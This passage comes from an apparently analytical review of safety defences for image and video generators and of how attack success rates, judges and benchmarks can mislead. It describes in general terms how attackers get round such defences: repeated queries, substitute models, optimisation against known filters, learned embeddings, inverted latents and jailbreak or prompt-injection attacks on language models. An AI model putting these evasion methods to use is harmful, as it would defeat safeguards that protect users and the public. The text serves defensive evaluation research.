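Liang, Qiu and colleagues tested SafeCA with the T2VSafetyBench prompts and four other attacks. For the attack that was weakest without a defence, SafeCA lowered the ASR from 25.56% to 9.51%. For the strongest, it cut the ASR by about two thirds, from 61.07% to 20.46%. The highest ASR with SafeCA was 24.33%. None of the attacks was tuned against SafeCA.

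They also compared SafeCA with other defences, including T2VShield, which some of them had helped develop. To measure fidelity, they generated videos from 100 harmless prompts with and without each defence and compared the frames by structural similarity, where 1 means the defence changed nothing.

| Defence | ASR, T2VSafetyBench | ASR, SafeWatch | Structural similarity, harmless prompts | Time per video |
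|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 28.3% | 1 | – |
| Keyword list | 45.4% | 19.3% | 1 | 0.02 s |
| VideoEraser | 43.3% | 15.3% | 0.11 | 672.7 s |
| SAFREE | 39.6% | 16.7% | 0.19 | 545.1 s |
| T2VShield | 29.7% | 15.0% | 0.38 | 17.1 s |
| SafeCA | 23.9% | 13.3% | 0.34 | 0.1 s |

SafeCA had the lowest ASR on both sets of prompts, though its lead over T2VShield on SafeWatch was less than two percentage points. SAFREE did much better here than in the nine-defence comparison, where it had almost no effect.

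T2VShield rewrites every prompt, including harmless ones, and a slightly different prompt can produce a quite different video. This side effect shows up in the fidelity column but barely changes FVD, because the new video looks as natural as the old one. Structural similarity is a strict measure that drops even when a person has moved a little to the left, but values of 0.34 and 0.38 mean that users with harmless prompts would get visibly different clips. T2VShield also did better than SafeCA on content drift (0.022 compared with 0.032), while SafeCA was ahead only on smoothness over time.

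The time column should also be read with caution. The figures for SAFREE and T2VShield are almost identical to those in the earlier comparison, which used a faster graphics card, so they were probably carried over. SAFREE's nine minutes very likely include generating the video, while the times for T2VShield and SafeCA cover only the extra work. SafeCA is still clearly faster than T2VShield, adding 0.1 seconds compared with the 17 seconds T2VShield needs for its language model and checks.

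SafeCA needs access to the denoiser, which closed services don't provide. For these services, Liang, Qiu and colleagues suggest running SafeCA on an open generator, tracing the unusual attention back to the words that caused it, and rewriting those words before sending the prompt on. They illustrate this with a single prompt for Sora and report no success rate, so the workaround has not been shown to work reliably. SafeCA would also be harder to apply to newer generators that use shared attention for text and image tokens, because it would first have to separate the prompt's contribution from the rest.

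## How are these defences measured, and what can the numbers hide?

SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embedding and the latent, barely changed the attack success rate (ASR) in one test but cut it by more than a quarter in another, although both tests took their prompts from the same benchmark. The ASR depends on the whole test, including the prompts, the generator and the judge, so it can change a great deal even when the defence stays the same.

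### What an attack success rate depends on

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for image generators presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, set five conditions for a successful jailbreak. The prompt must pass the prompt classifier, the generator must produce prohibited content, and the image must pass the output classifier. A judge must then confirm that the image is harmful, and the image must match the attacker's original request. Leaving out that last condition, the ASR is a product of two factors:

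$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{passes all filters})\times P(\text{judged harmful}\mid\text{passes all filters})$$

A test of the filters alone measures how often prompts get past them, but not how often the resulting images are harmful. For one attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of the prompts led to an image that passed both filters, but GPT-4o classified only 14.5% of those images as harmful, so the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.25%. Counting every bypass as a success would have given a rate about seven times as high.

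The choice of prompts affects both factors. Some collections contain many harmless prompts. When people relabelled I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly inappropriate prompts, Jin and colleagues found that 36.3% were safe or unrelated to image safety. A generator is very unlikely to produce prohibited content from these prompts, so they lower the ASR of any defence. They also distort tests of prompt classifiers, because blocking them counts as a correct detection. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the same problem in chatbot tests, where one comparison reported its highest ASR, over 80%, for a category of prompts that were often harmless.

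ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 40% for $p = 5\%$ and $k = 10$. The single-attempt ASR isn't enough to calculate this figure when some prompts succeed more often than others. If half of the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the single-attempt ASR is still 5%, but only 33% of prompts succeed within ten attempts.

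*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three language models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Image and video generators start from random noise, so they too give a new result when a prompt is repeated. Some researchers generate one image or clip per prompt, while others generate several and count the prompt as successful if any is harmful.

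The judge can change the result even more. In the same study, one family of attacks had a mean ASR of 96.0% when the judge matched keywords, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers. A judge's errors affect the measured rate in a predictable way. Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR, $r$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then on average

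$$\text{measured ASR} = r\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

On the images in JailbreakDiffBench, GPT-4o had $r = 86.4\%$ and $f = 2.9\%$. At these rates, a true ASR of 50% would be measured as 44.7%, and a true ASR of 2% as 4.6%. The judge would make a weak defence look slightly better than it is and a strong one considerably worse. The bias is harder to correct if the error rates differ between the systems being compared, for example because one defence produces blurred clips that are harder to classify.

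Many judges give a score, so the result also depends on a threshold. Miao and colleagues ask GPT-4o for a score from 0% to 100% and count a clip as unsafe above 50%. Their instructions assign 60% to clips that partly meet the definition but may be ambiguous. Raising the threshold to 70% would change all of these clips from successful attacks to failed ones without any change to the defence.

### Three benchmarks

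Benchmarks fix some of these choices so that different groups can compare results. The newest of the three in the table, *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests generators that animate a picture according to a text prompt.

| | T2VSafetyBench, 2024 | JailbreakDiffBench, 2025 | SafeGen-Bench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Text to video | Text to image | Start frame and text to video |
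| Harmful test cases | 5,151 prompts; 689 in the main test | 5,750 prompts for testing filters; 400 for testing attacks | 392 pairs of frame and prompt |
| Judge | GPT-4o on one frame per second, and people | GPT-4o, with a check by people | GPT-4o on several frames |
| Main result | Share of clips scored above 50% | Bypass rate and ASR | Mean unsafety score from 0 to 100 |

The conference version of T2VSafetyBench has 14 categories, two more than an earlier version. It takes 2,841 prompts from existing collections, 1,558 from GPT-4 and the remaining 752 from automated attacks on image generators, so only about 15% come from jailbreak methods. Papers that present a random sample of the benchmark as jailbreak prompts are mostly testing direct requests, which are easier for a prompt filter to recognise.

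Nine video generators produced one clip for each of the 689 prompts in the main test. The average share of unsafe clips ranged from 22.3% for Open-Sora-Plan to 58.0% for Open-Sora. Open-Sora-Plan has no safety filter, and Miao and colleagues attribute much of its low rate to its limited ability to render what the prompts described. No generator was safest in every category. Stable Video Diffusion produced no pornography, but 86% of its clips in the illegal-activities category were unsafe.

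At least three volunteers also rated each clip, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.775 with GPT-4o's. Later papers, including SafeGen-Bench, cite this result to justify using GPT-4o as the judge. But two sets of ratings can be highly correlated and still disagree on how many clips are unsafe. For copyright, GPT-4o flagged 18 of the 21 clips from the generator Kling (85.7%), while the volunteers flagged 8 (38.1%). The correlation was lowest, at 0.627, for harm that comes from linking separate elements over time. A judge that receives one frame per second may miss the connection.

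The judge receives the original prompt along with the frames, but is instructed to base its verdict on the frames. The prompt could still bias tests of defences that rewrite prompts, because an alarming prompt may make the judge more likely to rate an ambiguous clip as harmful. A paper on such a defence should state whether the judge received the user's prompt or the rewritten one.

JailbreakDiffBench tests the filters separately before testing whole systems. Its prompt-filter test uses 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful prompts and 2,000 jailbreak prompts. A keyword filter caught only 15.6% of the harmful prompts but had an accuracy of 68.2%. Llama Guard 3 flagged nothing and still had an accuracy of 68.1%, because most of the prompts were harmless. GPT-4o caught 90.8% of the harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 54.8% of the harmless ones. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, given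 a few examples, had the best accuracy (87.2%). It caught 76.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones.

For the attack test, Jin and colleagues ran five attacks on seven image generators, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter and a CLIP-based classifier as the image filter. Two of the attacks got past both filters in 50% to 59% of attempts, but their attack success rate (ASR) was only 1.75% to 8.25% because most of the images were harmless. The other three attacks got past the filters in at most 8.25% of attempts, but GPT-4o judged all the resulting images harmful. The ASR doesn't include the fifth condition, that the image match the original request, so it may count some images the attacker didn't want.

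People then checked the images, and the attack success rate based on their verdicts was never higher than the rate based on GPT-4o's. This suggests that they reviewed only the images GPT-4o had flagged. Such a check removes false alarms but can't find harmful images that GPT-4o missed. On this benchmark's own image set, GPT-4o missed 13.6% of the harmful images.

SafeGen-Bench covers a risk that the other two leave out, which is that a start frame and a text prompt may each look harmless but together produce an unsafe video. To find frames, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write captions for ten categories of harm and used CLIP to search image and video collections for matches. They also combined pictures of single people into scenes where two people could interact. GPT-4 then wrote a text prompt for each frame, and the researchers reviewed the pairs by hand.

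A text filter and an image filter, each working alone, failed to block 80% of the cases in seven of the ten categories. Of the five generators, CogVideoX had the highest mean unsafety score (44.5) and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest (17.1). These are averages of GPT-4o's scores, not percentages of unsafe videos. A generator that produces many mildly suspicious clips could have the same average as one that produces a few very harmful ones.

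The benchmark also scores how well each video follows its prompt. CogVideoX scored highest, with 66.8, and Gen-3 Turbo lowest, with 46.9, so some of Gen-3 Turbo's apparent safety probably comes from failing to follow prompts. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow prompts better and score worse on safety.

### Different scores for the same defence

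The table below compares two papers' results for SAFREE and T2VShield, a defence that rewrites the prompt and checks the finished clip. One paper is by Liang and colleagues, who developed T2VShield. In the other, Liang, Qiu and colleagues compared both defences with their own method, SafeCA, which weakens unusual attention values during generation. All the prompts come from T2VSafetyBench.

| Defence | Tested by | Generator | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Reduction |
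|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | T2VShield paper | CogVideoX | 55.6% | 55.3% | 1% |
| SAFREE | SafeCA paper | Not named | 54.29% | 39.64% | 27% |
| SAFREE | SafeCA paper | CogVideo | 62.14% | 36.51% | 41% |
| T2VShield | T2VShield paper | CogVideoX | 55.6% | 22.4% | 60% |
| T2VShield | T2VShield paper | Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% | 53% |
| T2VShield | T2VShield paper | Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% | 51% |
| T2VShield | T2VShield paper | Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% | 88% |
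| T2VShield | SafeCA paper | Not named | 54.29% | 29.73% | 45% |
| T2VShield | SafeCA paper | CogVideo | 62.14% | 34.29% | 45% |

Much of the gap between T2VShield's 29.73% attack success rate in the SafeCA test and its 9.1% to 14.7% on the commercial models Pika, Luma and Kling comes from differences in the undefended rates. Pika and Luma resisted around 70% of the prompts without T2VShield, which then roughly halved the number of successful attacks. In the SafeCA test, it reduced them by 45%, which is fairly similar. Only Kling's reduction was very different.

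Several differences in the set-up could explain the rest. T2VShield's ASR ranged from 17.8% to 33.6% in its own paper, depending on which language model rewrote the prompts. The SafeCA test may also have left out T2VShield's output check. The T2VShield paper reports an ASR of 29.7% and a mean GPT-4o risk score of 28.1 with rewriting alone, and the SafeCA paper reports 29.73% and 28.17 for T2VShield. The match could be a coincidence, but a missing output check would explain why T2VShield did worse in the later test.

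SAFREE's results are harder to reconcile. With 280 prompts, each ASR has a margin of sampling error of five to six percentage points either way, much less than the gap between 55.3% and 39.64%. One possible cause is the implementation. Liang and colleagues left the result for SAFREE on Open-Sora blank. They considered the method difficult to apply there because it needs access to the generator's internal representations. The SafeCA paper reports an ASR of 38.15% for the same combination, so its researchers must have adapted the method. The prompt samples, generator versions and strength of SAFREE's filtering may also have differed.

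*SAFREE* (2024) evaluated videos by giving GPT-4o 16 frames and asking for a yes-or-no verdict, rather than by scoring one frame per second. For images, SAFREE's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 3.4% to 58.5% across five prompt sets, a wider spread than the gap between the two later papers' figures. A single ASR for SAFREE therefore means little unless the prompt set is named.

Some of the rates don't fit the stated number of prompts. If each of 280 prompts produces one clip and one verdict, the ASR must be a multiple of 1/280, or about 0.36%. SAFREE's 39.64% corresponds to 111 successes, but T2VShield's 29.73% falls between 83 and 84. The 0.1% ASR that the T2VShield paper reports for unlearning is less than one success. These figures may be averages over several generations or verdicts, or they may exclude some prompts, and either would affect the comparison.

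### When the judge resembles the defence

If the same model filters the output and judges the result, the judge tends to miss the same harmful clips as the filter. Suppose a system produces 100 harmful clips and a filter catches 86. An independent judge that also recognises 86% of harmful clips would find about 12 of the remaining 14. A judge identical to the filter, with the same instructions and frames, would find none, so the measured attack success rate would be zero.

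A defence and a judge that use the same model can still disagree. In the comparison of nine defences by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4o served as both, and the ASR was still 47.2%. JailbreakDiffBench has a weaker version of the problem, because its prompt filter, GPT-4o-mini, and its judge, GPT-4o, come from the same developer. They probably share some blind spots, although one processes prompts and the other images.

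A defence can also learn to satisfy a judge without becoming safer. If developers choose its settings by repeatedly measuring the ASR with GPT-4o, they may end up with settings that exploit GPT-4o's mistakes. Judges from different model families, or people, can reveal this. The SafeCA paper gives both an automatic ASR and one from human reviewers for CogVideo:

| Defence | Automatic ASR | Human ASR |
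|---|---|---|
| None | 62.14% | 60.41% |
| Keyword list | 49.29% | 53.62% |
| SAFREE | 36.51% | 32.16% |
| T2VShield | 34.29% | 39.17% |
| VideoEraser | 31.14% | 29.11% |
| SafeCA | 27.56% | 33.41% |

SafeCA has the lowest ASR according to the automatic judge, but human raters place it third, behind VideoEraser and SAFREE. T2VShield falls from third to fourth. The human ratings make SafeCA's lead on this generator doubtful, but they don't prove that VideoEraser is better, because the gaps between the top three are small enough to be chance. On Open-Sora, SafeCA has the lowest ASR with both kinds of judge.

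### How much does the defence contribute?

A low ASR doesn't show which part of a system stopped the attacks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, examined this for models that answer questions about text and images. When a guardrail, a separate filter in front of the model, blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never runs. The researchers counted these messages and then the model's own refusals among the remaining requests. If the guardrail blocks $B$ requests and the model refuses $M$, the guardrail's share of the refusals is

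$$\frac{B}{B+M}.$$

The researchers tested the same text guardrail with two models, using 100 prompts per test. When the harmful request was inside an image, the guardrail blocked nothing. When the request was disguised as text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the prompts stopped. When the researchers gave the guardrail the original, undisguised request, it blocked 98 prompts, or 99% of those stopped, but no operator would have that request in practice.

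On one of these two models, a text guardrail blocked none of 100 requests hidden in images, but 91 were still refused. A guardrail that also accepts images blocked 99, and all 100 were refused. The total refusals therefore made the two guardrails appear almost equally good. The text guardrail also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in images. It didn't distinguish harmful images from harmless ones because it never received them.

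The study didn't test image and video generators, and its percentages don't carry over to them. Most generators aren't trained to refuse requests in words, so an attack that gets past the filters usually fails because the generator produces something harmless. The underlying problem is the same, however, and the T2VShield results give a rough idea of its size. With T2VShield, similar shares of prompts failed on Pika and Kling, but the defence contributed far more on Kling. On Pika, it raised the share from 68.7% to 85.3%, so it accounted for about a fifth of the failures. On Kling, it raised the share from 24.5% to 90.9% and accounted for nearly three quarters.

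Counting the prompts a filter blocks can overstate its contribution, because some of them would have produced harmless output anyway. A researcher can find out how many by running the blocked prompts through the unprotected generator in a closed test. For an output filter, the judge has to examine the blocked clips too.

Image-to-video generation has a close parallel to the 0% case, since a text filter can't detect anything in the start frame. Testing a prompt classifier on the original harmful request while the generator receives the disguised version would parallel the 99% case. Zhang, Guan and colleagues also found that the configuration with the best safety figure refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests on one family of models. A defence can always reach a low ASR by blocking nearly everything, so its false positive rate has to be measured at the same settings as its ASR.

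### When jailbreaks are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, while a public service may receive very few jailbreak prompts. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, $r$ the share of them that a filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate. The filter's precision, here the share of blocked prompts that really are jailbreaks, is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

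Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a filter catches 95% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 prompts, the filter blocks 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 95 of the 2,093 blocked prompts are jailbreaks, which is a precision of about 4.5%. In a benchmark with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, the same filter would have a precision of about 98%.

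The filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 50% precision on this service. A test with 300 harmless prompts is far too small to confirm such a rate. The most accurate prompt filter in JailbreakDiffBench, which has a false positive rate of 6.7%, would have a precision of only about 1%.

An operator could send blocked prompts to a second filter instead of refusing them immediately. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would have a precision of 69% and still catch 90% of jailbreaks. Real filters share many of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Because the first filter's precision is low, a service that suspended users after one blocked prompt would mostly suspend innocent people.

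### What zero successes can prove

After adversarial training, CogVideoX had an ASR of 0.0% in a test with 280 prompts. Even if the prompts had been independent and the judge perfect, this would not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 280 trials is $(1-p)^{280}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/280} \approx 1.1\%$$

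If no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

At a rate of 1.1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound is much weaker for any single category, because each of the 14 categories had only 20 prompts, and zero successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate of up to 13.9%. Similar prompts within a category weaken it further, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Above all, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts, not to those an attacker develops against this defence.

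### What a test report should state

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend explicit definitions of success, the same number of responses for every method, validated judges and a figure for cumulative failure over repeated attempts. For image and video generators, a report should state at least:

- where the prompts come from, how many are disguised, who checked that they are harmful, and whether any of them also served for training or tuning;
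- the exact version and settings of the generator, and its ASR without the defence on the same prompts;
- the number of attempts per prompt, and whether one harmful result is enough to count as a success;
- the judge's model, instructions and threshold, which frames and which prompt it receives, and its error rates compared with human labels;
- how many attempts each filter stopped, and the ASR of the whole system;
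- the false positive rate at the same settings, both on ordinary prompts from real users and on harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones;
- the number of successes and trials in each category, with confidence intervals;
- what the attacker could access, and whether the attack was adaptive.

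## How do attackers adapt, and which defences hold?

Adaptive attacks target the defence under test. Stored prompts were written earlier to get past other systems, and they don't change in response to the new defence. Real attackers try something else when a prompt fails. Several defences for image generators have held up in adaptive tests, but their own developers designed most of those tests.

### Why stored prompts give low figures

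Let $A$ be the set of attacks that somebody could mount against a defence $D$. The rate that matters to an operator is the worst one:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}}(D)=\max_{a\in A}\,\text{ASR}(D,a)$$

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker can choose any attack and needs only one that works. Researchers can try only a few of the possible attacks, so the success rate they measure is at best a lower bound on the worst case. A high rate shows that a defence is weak, but a low rate could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor.

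The clearest evidence comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model processes for its user). None withstood a strong adaptive attack. In one part of the study, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a pre-written attack succeeded in none.

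*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful stored attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for stored attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap on a Llama model was smaller, 11.5 percentage points. But the stored attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the paper calls a vulnerable subset, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

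These figures don't carry over directly to image generators, where an attack also has to produce the intended picture. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes an image defence that learns safety vectors for the prompt's embedding and uses a toxicity classifier as a gate. Its white-box tests let the attacker alter embeddings directly, within a fixed limit. The share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 9.13% when the attack targeted the safety vectors, and to 11.00% when it targeted the gate. The attack on the gate also made the pictures match their prompts less well, so the attacker lost some control over the result.

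### Five kinds of adaptation

The table lists the main ways in which attackers adapt and how a defender can respond.

| Adaptation | Access needed | Defences it weakens most | Defender's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute model | A public model similar to the target | Defences built on public encoders or classifiers | A classifier with different inputs and training data |
| Repeated queries | An account | Any defence that sometimes fails | Query limits and account-level monitoring |
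| Optimisation against the known defence | Weights, or detailed knowledge of the method | Single classifiers and steering methods | Several dissimilar checks; retraining on new attacks |
| Change of input channel | A service that accepts pictures or custom embeddings, or the weights | Prompt filters and text-based concept erasure | A check on every input and on the output |
| Retraining the generator | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Concept erasure and adversarial training | Training that resists fine-tuning; new tests after every change |

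An attacker can combine methods, for example by developing a prompt on a substitute model and then refining it through repeated queries to the target. White-box token searches such as UnlearnDiffAtk are partly adaptive because they follow the gradients of the erased model under test, but they use the same search design for every erasure method.

### Substitute models and repeated attempts

The public original is a good substitute for an erased generator because the two share most of their weights, while classifiers with different encoders have much less in common. Attackers can also make guardrails block harmless images. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked in 76% to 86% of attempts with white-box access to four open guard models, but in less than 4% when the same images were tried on another of the four.

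If an operator runs a public classifier unchanged, attackers can develop their attacks on an exact copy of it. Building the filter from a private encoder and private data makes it harder for attacks developed on other models to transfer.

An attacker needs no technical knowledge to query a generator repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds 3% of the time, 50 attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success, and more if the attacker learns from each refusal. A limit of ten attempts would reduce the chance to 26%, but it would also hinder ordinary users, who often revise a prompt many times.

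Account-level monitoring uses a person's history as well as the current prompt. Suppose that 3% of an attacker's attempts succeed, the filter blocks 90%, and the remaining 7% produce something harmless. If the service suspends an account at the fifth block, the attacker succeeds before then with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{0.90}{0.93}\right)^5\approx 15\%.$$

The fraction is the chance that the attacker is blocked again before succeeding. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises to 81%, so suspending accounts helps only if new ones are hard to get.

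At a false positive rate of 2%, a user who sends 250 harmless prompts can expect five blocks. The service should therefore consider the share of prompts blocked over a period, not the lifetime total, and have a person review the account before suspending it. Research papers usually test prompts in isolation, so there is little published evidence on how much these measures help.

### AEGIS and visual synonyms

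Visual synonyms are a form of indirect description in which the prompt describes something harmless that looks like prohibited content when the generator draws it. In July, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a defence against these prompts, AEGIS, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It is unrelated to the concept-erasure method of the same name.

They first compared the generator's internal activations for each prompt with those for an anchor, a short prompt that openly names the prohibited content. In the early denoising steps, visual synonyms behaved like harmless prompts. Their activations moved towards the anchor's only at intermediate steps. This delay could be a problem for detectors that decide after the first few steps, such as the short version of Latent Variable Defense.

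Next, they looked for the responsible attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. They trained a logistic regression to separate 60 unsafe prompts from 60 harmless ones, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. For violence, about 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance.

During generation, AEGIS changes only the selected heads. If $v$ is a head's output and $a$ its output for the anchor, the new output is

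$$v' = v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert},\qquad \omega=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right).$$

The gate $\omega$ is closed when the two outputs have no similarity and fully open when their cosine similarity reaches $\beta$. Huang and colleagues set $\beta=0.01$, which makes the gate close to an on/off switch, although they describe it as a proportional correction. For nudity, where $\alpha$ is 6, a head output of length 1 gets a push of length 6 away from the anchor whether its similarity is 0.3 or 0.02.

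The table shows the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that a nudity detector flagged. Receler is the earlier erasure method with adversarially trained add-on modules.

| Defence | Direct prompts | Ring-A-Bell token search | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| SAFREE | 13% | 77% | 44% |
| SafeGuider | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| Receler | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| AEGIS | 2% | 9% | 3% |

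SafeGuider's 37% is much higher than the maximum of 1.84% that its developers reported in their own adaptive test, although the two tests count success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The visual synonyms were not tuned against SafeGuider, which suggests that a new type of prompt can be more effective than a white-box search for prompts of a familiar type.

The detector's settings exaggerate the differences in the last column. Huang and colleagues also count bare feet, armpits and bellies as unsafe, which most services would allow. On visual synonyms, the detector marked 20 body parts in Receler's images and five in those from AEGIS. Without feet, armpits and bellies, the totals are five for Receler and four for AEGIS. AEGIS still clearly improves on the undefended generator, but its lead over Receler falls from 15 body parts to one.

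For violence, AEGIS reduced the attack success rate on visual synonyms from 65% to 0%. The test had only 121 prompts, so this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%. An automatic classifier again judged the images, and it may also flag images that show only the harmless thing in the prompt.

AEGIS increased the generation time from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds and hardly changed the quality of ordinary images. It was also tested on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a cook chopping tomatoes, but with only five prompts for each concept. Images generated with AEGIS matched these prompts better than images from the undefended generator. This is odd for a defence that only suppresses content, and may be due to chance.

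### How strong was the attack on AEGIS?

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows which heads AEGIS changes and can adjust a few vectors at the end of the prompt's embedding. The search minimises

$$L=\delta\,L_{\text{evade}}+(1-\delta)\,L_{\text{close}}$$

where $L_{\text{evade}}$ measures how strongly the selected heads respond in the anchor's direction and $L_{\text{close}}$ how far the embedding has moved from the original prompt's. Huang and colleagues varied the weight $\delta$. As it increased, the heads responded less, but the embedding moved far from the original. The ASR stayed near zero at every setting.

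They conclude that avoiding the selected heads doesn't bring back the prohibited content. The test supports this only weakly, because nothing in $L$ rewards a prohibited image. At low $\delta$, there is little pressure on the search to avoid the defence. At high $\delta$, it finds embeddings that avoid the defence but may no longer represent the prohibited content. Such embeddings might fail to produce that content on an undefended generator too, and the description of the test doesn't report how often they produce it with AEGIS switched off.

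The nearly on/off gate is another possible explanation. If the attack reduces a head's similarity from 0.3 to 0.02, $L_{\text{evade}}$ falls sharply but AEGIS intervenes just as strongly, so the attacker may never have escaped the intervention. If so, that is a strength of the design, but the test didn't show what happens when an attacker does escape. A stronger test would be run by another research group, measure success by the finished image, and let the attacker change the whole prompt.

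Even without an adaptive attack, AEGIS also did much worse on a newer generator, FLUX.1. Visual synonyms produced images flagged for nudity in 39.70% of cases, down from 85.39% without a defence, and Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 47.76%, down from 86.32%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the rates appear to come from different test sets. The undefended percentages match sets of 89 and 95 prompts, while most of the defended ones match a set of 67.

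### Retraining on the new attack

Huang and colleagues also retrained older defences on visual synonyms. For nudity, this reduced the synonyms' ASR from about 80% to 0% against ESD and from 17% to 0% against AdvUnlearn. Their figures show little harm to ordinary images, although they argue that such retraining is harmful. ESD's FID rose only from 69.41 to 70.45, and AdvUnlearn's improved from 77.37 to 70.24.

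As with prompt classifiers, retraining seems to work well against an attack once the defender has examples of it. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the retrained models still resisted older attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a study of prompt injection, found that adversarial training remained brittle when its examples covered too few attack strategies. *DiSCO* (2026), which proposes a black-box alternative, notes that defences built into a model's weights may need repeated updates as new failures appear. Each update also means testing the generator's image quality again.

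### Other ways into an erased model

A concept-erasure method that resists text prompts may fail against other kinds of input. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds on Stable Diffusion 1.4: text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. A learned embedding is a vector fitted to a reference picture, which people normally use to add their own pet or product to a generator's vocabulary. An inverted latent is the starting noise from which the generator can reproduce an existing picture, and image editors use it to change part of that picture while keeping the rest.

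The test used an object detector to measure how often ten erased everyday objects, such as cats, ships and lorries, returned. The erasure methods tested included ESD, Receler and UCE, which edits the attention matrices that process the prompt. Objects are easier to define and detect than most prohibited content, so the results may not carry over to nudity or violence.

| Input | No erasure | ESD | UCE | Receler |
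|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding from the original model | – | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, white-box | – | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent with empty prompt, from the original model | – | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

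Receler's adversarial training worked well against adversarial text and partly carried over to learned embeddings, but it gave almost no protection against inverted latents in the white-box setting. Its averages also obscure large differences between objects. With plain text prompts, cars returned in 50.7% of Receler's images and birds in 2.7%.

The rows labelled "from the original model" test transfer, because the attacker prepares the input on the public model and never uses the erased model's weights. Learned embeddings transferred only moderately at first. When Weng and colleagues slightly altered the reference pictures, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE but hardly changed for Receler. A low transfer rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that an erased model will resist inputs prepared on a substitute model.

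Inverted latents transferred best to UCE, probably because UCE changes only how the generator processes text and the prompt was empty. The erased object returned less often when the prompt named it, since erasure trains against such prompts.

The results for inverted latents don't prove that the generator still represents the concept. The attacker has to start with a picture that already contains the object, and the latent retains much of that picture, so the generator may only be redrawing what it received. Running the same test on a generator never trained on the object would show how much comes from the latent alone. The result still matters for editing services, where a user can upload a prohibited picture and ask for a variation.

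Weng and colleagues propose a repair called IRECE, which works during generation. At one chosen step, it uses the generator's attention to find the region associated with the erased object, marks that region in a mask $M$, and replaces it with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$x_t^{*}=(1-M)\odot x_t+M\odot\xi$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The generator then refills the region, leaving the rest of the picture largely intact. For white-box inverted latents, IRECE reduced the object's reappearance rate to 35.1% of images for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The attacks still succeeded this often even though they were not tuned against IRECE.

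An output classifier has an advantage because it checks the image itself, regardless of how the generator produced it. Text filters and text-based erasure need an equivalent for every new input channel a service adds.

### Retraining open weights

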